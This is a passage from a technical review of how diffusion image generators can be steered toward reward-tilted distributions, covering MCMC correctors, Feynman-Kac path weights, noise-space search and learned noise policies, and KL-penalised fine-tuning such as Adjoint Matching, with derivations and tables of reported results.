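| Energy network, Langevin | 81.3 | 54.8 |
| Energy network, Langevin with accept step | 85.4 | 63.9 |
| Energy network, HMC with accept step | 91.6 | 72.7 |

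With one position there is nothing to compose, so the target is the distribution the network was trained on, and the ordinary sampler already follows the right path. Yet HMC on the score network gains 8.3 points there, compared with 4.9 for five positions. Much of the improvement in the table must again come from reducing errors other than the one the corrector was meant to fix.

### Why an accept step needs an energy

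A Langevin chain with a finite step size settles on the wrong distribution. If the target is a Gaussian with variance v, the chain settles at variance v / (1 − η/(4v)), where η is the step size. At η = v the variance is a third too large, and at η = 4v the chain never settles. An image distribution is narrow in some directions and wide in others, so the narrowest direction limits the step size, and the chain then needs many steps to cover the widest. For targets whose tails fall off faster than a Gaussian's, the chain can diverge at any step size.

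The Metropolis correction removes this error. The sampler treats the Langevin step as a proposal to move from x to x′ and accepts it with probability

min{1, [G_t(x′) k(x | x′)] / [G_t(x) k(x′ | x)]},

where k(x′ | x) is the density with which the step proposes x′ from x. If it rejects, the image stays where it is. The chain then leaves G_t exactly unchanged at any step size. The normalising constant cancels, but the ratio G_t(x′)/G_t(x) remains, and the score doesn't supply it. The score gives only the slope of log G_t at a point. Adding up the slope along a line from x to x′ would give the ratio, but it takes several network evaluations, and a trained network's output need not be the slope of any function, so different routes can give different answers.

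Du and colleagues instead train a network to output a single number, an energy, that represents the unnormalised log density. The energy is minus the squared length of an ordinary network's output, and its gradient serves as the score. This approach requires a second backward pass and doubles memory and computation. It also makes it possible to tune the step size automatically, by aiming for an acceptance rate of 60 to 70 per cent, and to combine distributions into mixtures, such as "a beach or a plain". A mixture's score is an average of its components' scores, weighted by each component's density at that point, so it cannot be computed from the scores alone.

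*MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition* (2023) derives an approximate accept step from a pretrained score network without retraining, and reports results close to those of energy networks. This matters because almost all large generators are score networks.

For a score network, Du and colleagues show that repeating the ordinary denoising update at one noise level is almost a Langevin step, except that it adds only half the noise variance its drift requires. The chain therefore settles on the square of the density, which corresponds to a temperature of 1/2 rather than the 1/√2 they report. On a guided path, this would make the target for strength γ much sharper, so the noise needs to be multiplied by √2.

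### Weighting the paths instead

Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, leave the guided sampler as it is and compute how far it strays from G_t. The derivation rests on the equation for how noising changes a log density ℓ_t:

∂ℓ_t/∂t = −∇·f − f·∇ℓ_t + ½ g_t² (Δℓ_t + ‖∇ℓ_t‖²),

where f is the drift of the noising process. Both log p_t(x | c) and log p_t(x) obey it. Multiply the first equation by γ, the second by 1 − γ, and add them. Every term combines into the matching term for log G_t except the squared one, because

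γ‖s_c‖² + (1 − γ)‖s_u‖² = ‖γ s_c + (1 − γ) s_u‖² − γ(γ − 1)‖s_c − s_u‖².

Going from clean to noisy, G_t therefore loses probability at places where the two scores differ, faster than noising alone would explain. A sampler runs the other way and must put that probability back. The guided sampler's own motion accounts for the rest of the equation, so each path needs the weight

w = exp(½ γ(γ − 1) ∫ g_t² ‖s_c − s_u‖² dt).

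This weight is the reciprocal of the factor by which the deterministic guided sampler departs from the tilt in Jiang and Ma's formula, so it restores the images that guidance makes too rare. In the Gaussian example, the two scores differ most far from zero, so the weights favour images far from zero and raise the stochastic sampler's variance from 0.583 back to 0.667.

The weight uses only the two scores that guidance has already computed, so it requires no extra network evaluations per particle. For a product of two prompts' distributions, the weight is the exponential of ∫ g_t² s_1·s_2 dt, which is large when both scores point the same way. The particles can then be resampled at intermediate steps, as in any particle sampler. With exact scores and small steps, the output converges to the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows.

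Skreta and colleagues compared generated samples with reference samples on a standard physics problem, a system of thirteen interacting particles. They trained a sampler at one temperature and raised its density to a power to reach a lower one. Without weights, the guided scores left an average gap of 14.7 between the generated and reference energy distributions. With weights, the gap was 6.3. For a variant that added less noise, the weights raised this gap slightly, from 6.5 to 7.0, but more than halved the error in the distances between particles.

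On Stable Diffusion XL the weights were too uneven, because their logarithm sums a squared difference over every coordinate of the image and multiplies it by γ(γ − 1)/2, which is about 12 at γ = 5.5 and about 24 at γ = 7.5. Skreta and colleagues found that the images in a batch came out nearly identical, even in large batches, so they ran a separate batch of 64 particles for each image. They also tried a "clipped" version that divides the log weights by a constant and resamples during only part of the run. It gave about 16 distinct images from 1,024 particles. The table shows their results for eight prompts that each ask for two objects in two colours.

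| Method | γ | CLIP score | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | 7.5 | 36.71 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Full weights | 5.5 | 36.72 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Clipped weights | 5.5 | 37.85 | 1.13 | 0.28 |

The comparison changes γ along with the correction and gives the corrected samplers 64 times the computation, so it can't isolate the effect of the weights. The best of 64 guided images would be a fairer baseline. The clipped version scored best on all three measures, but it isn't exact, because shrinking the log weights leaves its output distribution somewhere between that of plain guidance and the tilted target.

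### Adding noise and denoising again

Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*, start from the noised tilt and ask what guidance leaves out of its score. The answer is

(γ − 1) ∇R_γ(p(x_0 | x_t, c) ‖ p(x_0 | x_t)),

where R_γ is the Rényi divergence, R_γ(a ‖ b) = log E_b[(a/b)^γ] / (γ − 1), a measure of how far a is from b. It compares the clean images that x_t may become with the prompt and without it. The missing term pushes noisy images towards places where the prompt still makes a large difference to the outcome, and so stops them from committing too early. It shrinks in proportion to σ² as the noise level σ goes to zero, which means that guidance is nearly right at low noise.

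CFGIG uses strong guidance only at noise levels up to a modest σ_*. It generates a first image with weak or no guidance, then repeatedly adds noise up to σ_* and denoises with strong guidance. With an exact denoiser, this Markov chain would leave the tilted distribution unchanged, since noising a sample from the tilted distribution gives a sample from its noised version and exact denoising reverses that step. With CFG as the denoiser, the chain's limiting distribution differs from the tilted one by an amount proportional to σ_*².

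The table shows the size of the trade-off in the Gaussian example at γ = 2, starting from the unguided variance of 1. The target variance is 0.667.

| Added noise σ_*² | After 2 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.915 | 0.676 | 0.656 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.522 |

When the noise is small, the chain's limit is nearly correct but takes many rounds to reach. The chain reaches its limit at once if the noise is large, but that limit is close to the 0.5 of ordinary deterministic guidance. The value after two rounds at σ_*² = 1 is good because two errors happen to cancel.

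On ImageNet at 512 × 512, Moufad and colleagues gave every method 32 solver steps. Their method used 12 for the first image and 10 for each of two refinement rounds. With the smaller of two generators, FID fell from 2.30 under CFG to 1.78, and recall, the share of real images that the generated ones cover, rose from 0.57 to 0.59. With the larger generator, FID fell from 1.81 to 1.48. Applying guidance only within a band of noise levels, a much simpler change, gave an FID of 1.71 with the smaller generator and 1.50 with the larger. Moufad and colleagues chose their settings by searching for the lowest FID, which compares the images with real photographs, not with the tilted distribution. More than two rounds made the results worse because each round then had too few solver steps to restore fine detail.

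The amount of extra work differs widely between the methods.

| Method | Published image setting | Work per image compared with the uncorrected sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Annealed MCMC | cubes, 100 noise levels | about 40 further gradient evaluations per level |
| Annealed MCMC | ImageNet, 1,000 noise levels | 6 further gradient evaluations per level |
| Predictor-corrector guidance | Stable Diffusion XL | K further guided steps per level |
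| Feynman–Kac correctors | Stable Diffusion XL, 100 steps | 64 particles per image |
| CFGIG | ImageNet, 32 solver steps | none |

### Distant clusters and inaccurate scores

All the chains rely on mixing, but a Langevin chain rarely crosses a region of very low density between two clusters of images. Noise helps because it merges the clusters at the start of a run, but the correct proportions can change after the clusters separate. Suppose a ten-dimensional distribution has two equally likely, distant clusters with standard deviations 1 and 0.5, and the target is its square. The target gives the narrow cluster 99.9 per cent of the probability, but at noise variance 4 the squared noisy density gives it only 69 per cent. If no chain crosses between the clusters once the noise falls below that level, about 69 per cent of the samples end in the narrow one. Running the chains longer within each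 cluster would make the samples there look correct but would not change this proportion.

Path weights can move probability between clusters without any particle crossing, by copying particles in one cluster and dropping particles in the other. This only works if particles survive in both clusters, but on Stable Diffusion XL the weights were so uneven that few particles survived.

Slow mixing also explains part of the diversity that Moufad and colleagues report. A small σ_* leaves each image in the cluster where the first, weakly guided pass put it, so the proportions between clusters stay close to those of the prompted distribution. These proportions match the tilted distribution only if the clusters have about the same reward. When Moufad and colleagues raised σ_*, recall fell because the images no longer depended on the first pass and the method behaved like ordinary guidance.

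Composition fails when two distributions hardly overlap. Their product then puts its probability in regions that are rare under both, where neither network had much training data. Du and colleagues show an example of two disjoint distributions whose product their sampler can't generate.

Taking more steps does not remove errors in the learned score. A corrector run for longer converges to the distribution that the learned score implies, as Bradley and Nakkiran note, and the path weights come from the same network. Guidance also magnifies some of these errors. At γ = 7.5 the guided score is 7.5 s_c − 6.5 s_u, so an error that both scores share keeps its original size, but independent errors of equal size grow about tenfold. An accept step based on a learned energy makes the chain exact for that energy but does not correct errors in the energy itself.

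## What distribution does a search over the initial noise produce?

Correctors and path weights repair a sampler at many noise levels. With a deterministic sampler, the initial noise determines the image, so only that noise is left to adjust. Here z denotes the initial noise (x_T in the earlier sections) and G the frozen generator's map from noise to image, so that x_0 = G(z). A search over z does not change the network's weights. It is most practical with distilled generators, because they take few steps and each trial is quick.

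### The tilt carried back to the noise

Draw the noise from the tilted noise density

q*(z) = N(z; 0, I) exp(λ r(G(z))) / Z_λ

instead of from the Gaussian. The images G(z) then follow the tilt exactly. To see this, take any function f of an image:

E_{q*}[f(G(z))] = (1/Z_λ) E_{z∼N(0,I)}[f(G(z)) exp(λ r(G(z)))]

= (1/Z_λ) E_{x_0∼p}[f(x_0) exp(λ r(x_0))]

= E_{p_λ}[f(x_0)].

The first line follows from the definition of q*, the second holds because G turns Gaussian noise into samples from the base distribution p, and the third follows from the definition of the tilt. Two distributions that give every function the same average are the same distribution. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof in this form, which requires neither an inverse nor a derivative of G. Here p is the distribution of G's own outputs, so for a distilled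 generator it is the distilled model's distribution, not that of the slower model it imitates.

For the prompt with three kinds of image, suppose z is a single standard normal number and G produces A when z is below 0.253, B when z is between 0.253 and 1.282, and C when z is above 1.282. These cuts give the base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At λ = 1, the tilted density is the bell curve multiplied by 0.464 in the A region, 1.262 in the B region and 3.430 in the C region, so it jumps by a factor of e at each cut. The areas under the tilted density in the three regions are 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343, which are the tilted probabilities from the first section.

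Other noise densities produce the same image distribution, such as one that puts all of C's probability on the single point z = 1.5. *Noise Hypernetworks* proves that, among all the densities that produce the tilted image distribution, q* has the smallest KL divergence from the Gaussian. The divergence between two noise densities equals the divergence between their image distributions plus a term for how differently they spread probability over the noises that lead to the same image. This term is zero for q* and the Gaussian, so in the example q* has a divergence of 0.30 nats from the Gaussian, the same as the tilted image distribution has from the original one. For any other noise density q, the divergence of its image distribution from the tilted one is at most the divergence of q from q*.

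Under a deterministic sampler, the soft value of an initial noise z is λ r(G(z)), so one run of the generator and the reward model computes it exactly. The remaining difficulty is sampling from q*, a density over thousands of dimensions.

### Best of n

The simplest search draws n Gaussian noises, generates an image from each and keeps the image with the highest reward. Let F(r) be the probability that a base image has reward at most r. The best of n images has reward at most r only if all n do, which happens with probability F(r)^n. If ties have probability zero, the density of the winning image is

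q_n(x_0) = n F(r(x_0))^(n−1) p(x_0).

The best-of-n distribution is a tilt of the base distribution, with log F(r) in place of the reward and λ = n − 1. It therefore depends only on how the reward ranks images. Doubling every reward changes the reward tilt at a given λ but does not change the best-of-n distribution.

When rewards come in levels, as in the running example, the probability that the winner has a given level is F^n at that level minus F^n at the level below. For n = 4 this gives 0.6⁴ = 0.130 for A, 0.9⁴ − 0.6⁴ = 0.527 for B and 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344 for C. The table compares best-of-4 and best-of-8 with the tilts that have the same mean reward.

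| Distribution | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL to base (nats) | Chance of same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.130 | 0.527 | 0.344 | 1.21 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Tilt at λ = 1.25 | 0.210 | 0.366 | 0.424 | 1.21 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.017 | 0.414 | 0.570 | 1.55 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| Tilt at λ = 1.91 | 0.083 | 0.281 | 0.636 | 1.55 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

No value of λ makes the tilt reproduce best-of-4 here. A tilt multiplies the odds of B over A and of C over B by the same factor, because each is one point of reward above the last. Best-of-4 multiplies the odds of B over A by 8.1 and those of C over B by only 2.0. It reduces the share of A much more than the tilt does, and it also produces less C, because it can return C only if C is among the four draws.

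Best-of-n has only a slightly larger KL divergence from the base than the tilt with the same average reward. Without ties, its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, whatever the base and the reward, and ties can only lower it. It is therefore at most 0.64 nats for n = 4, 2.50 for n = 32 and 5.69 for n = 800. If rewards are normally distributed across the base images, best-of-32 raises the average by about 2.07 standard deviations, and the tilt with the same average has a divergence of 2.14 nats, compared with 2.50 for best-of-32.

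As n grows, the output concentrates on the base images with the highest reward. In the example, the share of C is 1 − 0.9^n, which reaches 97 per cent at n = 32, and the divergence approaches log 10 = 2.30 nats. If the reward is continuous, the divergence keeps growing like log n. Increasing n therefore does not make best-of-n converge to a tilt at a fixed λ, whereas resampling the same n images with the weights from the first section does converge to it.

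### Climbing instead of sampling

Random draws use no information about which direction in noise space improves the image. If the generator and the reward are differentiable, a search can start from one random noise and follow the gradient of

log q*(z) = −‖z‖²/2 + λ r(G(z)) + constant.

Gradient ascent on the log of the tilted noise density finds a peak of that density but does not sample from it. For example, in one dimension with G(z) = z and r = x_0, the tilted density is N(λ, 1). Runs of gradient ascent in small steps start from N(0, 1). By the time their mean has covered half the distance to λ, their standard deviation has fallen to 0.5, and eventually every run converges to λ. Adding Gaussian noise of variance 2η to every step of size η turns the ascent into Langevin dynamics, the random walk of the previous section. For small steps, its long-run distribution is the target, N(λ, 1).

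In high dimensions a peak of the Gaussian density is also a bad place for an image generator to start. The distilled generator SD-Turbo takes noise with 16,384 coordinates. Random noise of that size nearly always has a length close to √16,384 = 128, while the density peaks at length zero, which the generator never sees in training. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, therefore replace the Gaussian term by the log-likelihood of the noise's length,

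K(z) = (d − 1) log ‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2,

where d is the number of coordinates. K is largest at length √(d − 1), where random noise lies. Their method climbs K plus a weighted sum of four scores: ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and a CLIP score for the match between image and prompt. It backpropagates through a one-step generator, which avoids the unstable gradients of a long sampling run. With up to 50 steps it takes 20 to 50 seconds per image, whereas earlier noise optimisation through multi-step generators took 10 to 40 minutes.

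K is a reasonable penalty for a search but the wrong log-density for a sampler. As a density over noise vectors, exp(K) is the Gaussian multiplied by ‖z‖^(d−1), and its samples would have a length of about 181 instead of 128. Adding Langevin noise to ReNO would therefore not produce samples from the tilted distribution. K also depends only on length, so it does not penalize a vector whose coordinates all equal 1, which has length 128 but looks nothing like a random draw.

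The variety of directions in ReNO's output comes from the random starts, and only early stopping preserves it. If the search ran to convergence, all starts that reached the same peak would give the same image. Eyring and colleagues deliberately stop early because the optimal noise would exploit flaws in the reward models. They demonstrate this with a reward for one colour channel. The search first recolours a car and then begins to recolour the background, but after ten steps the picture is satisfactory and still shows a car. They attribute the absence of collapse to the well-calibrated generator and the penalty, but the small number of steps must also contribute.

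The default settings listed by Shin and colleagues limit how far the search can move the noise. The search clips each gradient to length 0.1, multiplies it by a learning rate of 5 and adds momentum of 0.9. A dozen such updates can move the noise by at most about 31 units, while two independent noises lie about 181 apart. After 50 updates the limit is about 210, so the settings no longer prevent two runs from meeting.

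Gradients fail altogether in the running example, where the reward is flat inside each region and jumps at the cuts. A zeroth-order search uses reward values alone. It perturbs the noise M times, scores the images, and estimates a direction as

(1 / ((M − 1)σ)) Σ_i (r_i − r̄) ε_i,

where r_i is the reward of G(z + σε_i) and r̄ is the average of the M rewards. This is the gradient of the reward averaged over a Gaussian neighbourhood of z, and the averaging smooths the jumps into slopes. ZeNO, a search of this kind, uses 16 perturbations in each of about 30 iterations, some 480 generator runs for one image. It accepts rewards that have no gradient, such as file size, but it still climbs and so inherits the loss of spread.

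### Learning the tilted noise

Test-time searches repeat all this work for every image. A network trained once to turn Gaussian noise into tilted noise would avoid the repetition, and it would also sample instead of climb. The natural objective is the one from the first section, moved into noise space: among the noise distributions q that the network can produce, maximise

E_q[r(G(z))] − (1/λ) KL(q ‖ N(0, I)).

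Its optimum is q*. The difficulty lies in the KL term, because the density of a network's output is expensive to compute.

*Noise Hypernetworks* trains a network f to output a correction, so that the generator receives z + f(z). The exact KL divergence is then

E[½‖f(z)‖² + Tr J(z) − log |det(I + J(z))|],

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The training loss keeps only the first term. The paper bounds the error by d(−log(1 − L) − L) when f changes by at most L times any change in its input, with L < 1, and calls it negligible for small L. But d is large. SANA-Sprint, one of the generators in the experiments, has 32,768 noise coordinates, so the bound is 176 nats at L = 0.1 and still 1.6 nats at L = 0.01. Training doesn't enforce any limit on L, though it starts from f = 0 and penalises large corrections.

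Omitting these terms changes the optimum. The remaining objective is the reward minus a transport cost, the average squared distance that the noises move. Optimizing it moves each noise to the best point nearby, with no penalty for crowding noises together. With G(z) = z and r = −x_0²/2, the loss is smallest at f(z) = −λz/(1 + λ). The resulting samples have variance 1/(1 + λ)², whereas the tilted distribution has variance 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 3 these variances are 0.0625 and 0.25, and L is 0.75, inside the range where the bound applies. For a linear reward, the best correction is a constant shift, so the omitted terms vanish and the method is exact.

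Outsourced Diffusion Sampling (ODS), which Venkatraman and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains a small diffusion model to generate the noise. Its target is N(z; 0, I) r(G(z))^β, a tilt with log r as the reward and β as the inverse temperature. The loss compares the probability of a whole sampling path under the trained model with the path's probability under the prior times the reward factor, and it is zero on all paths only if the model samples the target exactly. This is the cleanest guarantee among the learned methods here, but it holds only for a perfectly trained network. Shin and colleagues reran ODS on SANA-Sprint with β = 500 for the Aesthetic Score, which makes the reward factor about e^48 times larger for an image scoring 6.6 than for one scoring 6.0. The average score rose only from 6.29 to 6.38, so the trained model was still far from the target.

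Shin and colleagues' own method, Noise Policy Optimization (NPO), uses a flow model of about 14 million parameters, small compared with the generator, to carry Gaussian noise towards q*. Training samples noise vectors from the current flow, scores the resulting images, and subtracts the average reward for the prompt. Fresh noise is then added to each vector z, and the flow learns to reconstruct the vectors that scored above average and to avoid the rest. The flow's reconstruction error replaces its log density, so training needs only the final noise vectors, not the sampling path.

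Three approximations separate NPO from q*. The reconstruction error bounds the log density only under one weighting of the noise levels, and with that weighting the reward barely improved, so the experiments use another. A heuristic ratio corrects for the difference between the flow that drew the samples and the flow in training. A squared difference between the flow and a reference flow, weighted equally at all noise levels, replaces the KL term. Shin and colleagues tune the coefficient of this penalty separately for each generator and reward, looking for a stable rise in reward. The λ of the resulting distribution, if it has one, is unknown.

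Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, avoid the density with a bound. Their method, LeNO, adds a learned shift m(z) and Gaussian noise of size σ to z, then rescales the result to the original length. Without the shift, this step leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, since it keeps the length and makes the direction uniform. The data-processing inequality, by which no map can increase a KL divergence, then gives

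KL(q ‖ N(0, I)) ≤ E‖m(z)‖² / (2σ²).

This holds for any network, with no condition on its derivatives. The reward minus the bound is a lower limit on the true objective, so increasing it raises the objective's guaranteed minimum.

LeNO's bound can be loose, however. In the one-dimensional example with a linear reward, if the rescaling is replaced by division by √(1 + σ²), the tilt shifts the mean by λ, while the best solution under the bound shifts it by only λσ²/(1 + σ²), or λ/26 at the paper's σ = 0.2. This shift is too small for the nominal λ, whereas the shift in *Noise Hypernetworks* is too large. The bound penalizes every move from a given starting noise and leaves the distribution of starting noises untilted, which is the same bias that step-by-step reweighting had in the section on the soft value.

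In practice LeNO's λ disappears too. Training compares 32 shifts of the same noise and divides their rewards by the spread within the group, and the penalty weight is set by hand. Kim and colleagues point out that this normalisation keeps the direction of each local update but changes the relative weight of different noises. In their tests, when the shift depended only on the prompt and not on z, the reward improved a little and then stalled, because the best direction differs from one noise to the next.

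### What the speed buys, and what happens to variety

Shin and colleagues compared NPO with test-time searches on one-step SD-Turbo, with the Aesthetic Score as the reward.

| Method | Aesthetic Score | Generator evaluations | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 6.09 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Best-of-32 | 6.57 | 32 | 2.51 |
| ReNO | 6.52 | 13 | 2.42 |
| ZeNO | 6.50 | 482 | 30.78 |
| NPO | 6.46 | 1 | 0.15 |

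NPO is 16 times faster than ReNO and 205 times faster than ZeNO, excluding its training time, but gets slightly less reward than any of the searches. Best-of-32 scored highest and took about as long as ReNO. Its departure from the base is known to be at most 2.50 nats, while the other rows have no such limit.

Diversity depended on the reward. Shin and colleagues measured it with LPIPS, a perceptual distance between images for the same prompt, on SANA-Sprint with four steps. Optimising the Aesthetic Score gave an LPIPS of 0.66, against 0.63 for the unmodified generator, and ImageReward, which NPO was not optimising, stayed level. Optimising compressibility, which rewards small image files, halved LPIPS from 0.64 to 0.32 and cut ImageReward from 0.98 to 0.32. Flow-GRPO, which changes the generator's weights, reduced LPIPS to 0.11 and ImageReward to −2.00, though it also increased compressibility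 more.

Some of NPO's loss of variety on compressibility is probably due to the target. Small files come from plain pictures, which resemble one another, so an exact tilt would lose variety too. Separating the target's share of the loss from the method's requires knowing λ, even with a frozen generator, because the noise policy can still send most of its noises to a few places.

Kim and colleagues report almost no loss of diversity for LeNO. On 100 prompts with eight images each, LPIPS and a second measure based on image features both stayed at or above 97.7 per cent of their levels for the base generator, SDXL-Turbo. However, this check covers only the first 800 training steps, and the training configuration lists 5,000. Rewards had risen modestly by the end of training. ImageReward went from 0.76 to 1.02 with a single correction, compared with 0.94 for a retrained noise hypernetwork and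 1.20 for the best of 800 images. A mild tilt would also keep most of the variety, so these results are compatible with a correct sample at a small λ, but they are equally compatible with small shifts of each noise sample that do no reweighting.

GenEval is a better test of usefulness, because none of these methods trained on it. *Noise Hypernetworks* reports that its method raised SANA-Sprint's score from 0.70 to 0.75 and took 0.3 seconds per image. Best-of-n reached 0.79 in 15 seconds, and ReNO reached 0.81 in 30. Fine-tuning the generator's own weights on the same rewards lowered the score to 0.67. In Kim and colleagues' rerun, the base model scored 0.67, the hypernetwork 0.71, and LeNO, which needed no reward gradients, 0.70.

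Learning and searching can also be combined. Picking the best of 50 LeNO images raised ImageReward to 1.44, higher than the best of 800 images from the unmodified generator, with an eighth of the network evaluations. The selected images still follow the best-of-n law, but with LeNO's distribution as the base. They diverge from that distribution by at most 2.93 nats, and their total divergence from SDXL-Turbo is unknown.

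## Does fine-tuning with a KL penalty converge to the tilt?

A noise policy must produce the whole tilt by choosing the initial noise x_T. Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights instead, so every denoising step can contribute. The usual objective, given in the first section, is the average reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the base model. Optimizing it perfectly yields the tilt if the training sampler's output is independent of its initial noise. Several widely used methods don't meet that condition, and some omit the penalty.

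### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, using the rewards those actions lead to. For a stochastic sampler, the state is the noisy image x_t with its prompt, the action is the next image x_{t−1}, and the policy is the denoising step p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) of a model with weights θ. The reward r(x_0) comes only after the last step.

The ideal penalty would be the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and base distributions of finished images. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, explain that flow models give no reliable density for a finished image, so the standard approach compares whole sampling paths:

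E_θ[r(x_0)] − (1/λ) KL(p_θ(x_0, …, x_T) ‖ p(x_0, …, x_T)).

Both models start from the same Gaussian noise, so the path divergence is a sum over steps. If the two models' steps have means μ_θ and μ and the same variance τ_t², step t contributes the average of

‖μ_θ(x_t) − μ(x_t)‖² / (2τ_t²).

The path divergence can be computed during training from two network outputs. It is never smaller than the image divergence, because two samplers can reach the same images by different paths.

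### The optimum keeps the initial noise

The path objective has the same form as J from the first section, with paths in place of images, but the model can't change how often each x_T occurs. It can only tilt the paths that leave each x_T. The optimum is therefore

p*(x_0 | x_T) = p(x_0 | x_T) exp(λ r(x_0) − V_T(x_T)),

with x_T still drawn from the ordinary Gaussian. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call the leftover V_T the initial value function bias.

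In the running example, suppose 60 per cent of initial noises always lead to A and the other 40 per cent lead to B or C at odds of 3 to 1, which reproduces the base probabilities. At λ = 1, the first group can still produce only A. In the second group, B has weight 0.75e = 2.04 and C has weight 0.25e² = 1.85, so their shares of that group become 52 and 48 per cent.

| Distribution at λ = 1 | A | B | C | Mean reward | J |
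|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Optimum of the path objective | 0.600 | 0.210 | 0.190 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Tilt | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 1.06 | 0.77 |

A larger λ doesn't fix this. As λ grows, the path optimum approaches 60 per cent A and 40 per cent C, while the tilt approaches C alone.

With a deterministic sampler, V_T(x_T) equals λ r(x_0), so the exponent is zero and the optimum is the unchanged base model. This is because the KL penalty for any change in the mean goes to infinity as τ_t goes to zero, so the penalty stays finite only if the mean does not change.

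With a sampler that adds a moderate amount of noise, fine-tuning moves the model only part of the way to the tilt. Let the base be N(0, 1) with reward r = x_0, and let ρ be the correlation between x_T and x_0. The tilt moves the mean by λ, but the path optimum moves it by only λ(1 − ρ²). If a_t² + σ_t² = 1 and the sampler adds noise at a constant rate of 1 over a run of unit length, ρ is e^(−1/2) = 0.61 and the model makes 63 per cent of the required shift.

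### Forgetting the noise

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues propose fixing this with a memoryless noise schedule. During training, the sampler adds fresh noise at the same rate, g_t², as the noising process. For straight-line flow matching this rate is 2t/(1 − t), which is infinite at pure noise and zero at the clean image. The heavy noise in the early steps makes x_0 independent of x_T, so V_T is constant and the path optimum produces the tilt. DDPM, the original stochastic sampler for diffusion models, already has this property, but most generators now run deterministically, so a developer has to switch schedules for training.

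Other schedules can also erase the initial noise, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only a model trained on this schedule can use any sampler afterwards, including a deterministic one, and still produce the tilt. This is because the fine-tuned network has to serve as the score of the noised tilt. Lee and colleagues reach the same condition from their regression formula. If training uses c times the memoryless noise variance, the score changes by 2c/(1 + c) times the gradient of the soft value, and this factor is 1 only at c = 1.

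In *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems*, Tauberschmidt, Fellenz and colleagues (2025) choose c below 1 to stabilise training. In theory their sampler's output is still independent of x_T, so it reaches the tilt if generation uses the same schedule. Generation with a deterministic sampler does not reach the tilt. In the linear Gaussian example, the mean then moves by 2λ/(1 + c), which is a third too far at c = 0.5.

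In 2024 Uehara and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which keeps the training schedule unchanged and trains a model to draw the tilted starting noise that step-by-step reweighting requires. In the running example, this would raise the share of the second group of noises from 40 to 72 per cent, and the tilted steps would then complete the tilt. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that the method requires learning a value function, training a second generative model for the noise and solving two control problems.

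### Adjoint Matching

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues pair the memoryless schedule with a training algorithm, Adjoint Matching, for rewards that have a gradient. Each round has three stages.

1. Run the current model with memoryless noise and store the path x_T, …, x_0.
2. Start from the gradient λ∇r(x_0) and carry it back along the path. At each step of length h towards the noise, replace the vector a by a + h Bᵀa, where B is the matrix of derivatives of the base sampler's drift at x_t.
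3. Train the network so that its change of score, s_θ(x_t) − s_t(x_t), matches the vector a at every step of the path.

An exact derivative of the objective would also include terms for how the correction changes with x_t. These terms average to zero once the model is optimal, so the algorithm omits them, which saves computation and can reduce variance. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the optimal correction is the only stationary point of the resulting loss. The method is therefore exact in the limit of unlimited training, a flexible enough network and fine steps.

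In the Gaussian example with r = −x_0²/2, the target becomes more accurate during training. The vector propagated back to x_t is −λ a_t x_0. At the start of training, x_0 follows the base model and has mean a_t x_t given x_t, so the average target is −λ a_t² x_t. This equals the plug-in gradient and is too large by a factor of 1 + λσ_t². As the model approaches the tilt, the mean of x_0 approaches a_t x_t / (1 + λσ_t²), and the average target approaches the exact gradient.

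Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned a text-to-image flow model on ImageReward and scored its images for 1,000 test prompts with measures not used in training. The table gives their results with a deterministic sampler. Diversity is the average distance between images for one prompt in the feature space of DreamSim, a model of visual similarity. DRaFT-1, the strongest baseline, optimises the reward through the last sampling step without a KL penalty.

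| Model | CLIP score | PickScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 28.32 | 18.15 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 31.41 | 19.57 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 2,500 | 31.64 | 19.71 | 24.12 | 39.88 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 31.65 | 19.76 | 24.49 | 37.24 |
| DRaFT-1 | 30.95 | 19.37 | 24.37 | 27.39 |

At about the same HPSv2 score, Adjoint Matching keeps 66 per cent of the base model's diversity and DRaFT-1 keeps 48. That is a real advantage, but it is little evidence of convergence to the tilt. At λ = 1,000, a difference of 0.01 in ImageReward multiplies the odds between two images by e^10, about 22,000. A model close to that tilt would produce almost only the highest-reward kind of image for each prompt. The measured diversity is hard to reconcile with this, so the models probably stopped well short of their nominal targets. Every method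 in the comparison had roughly the same training time, which may have limited the departure from the base more than λ did.

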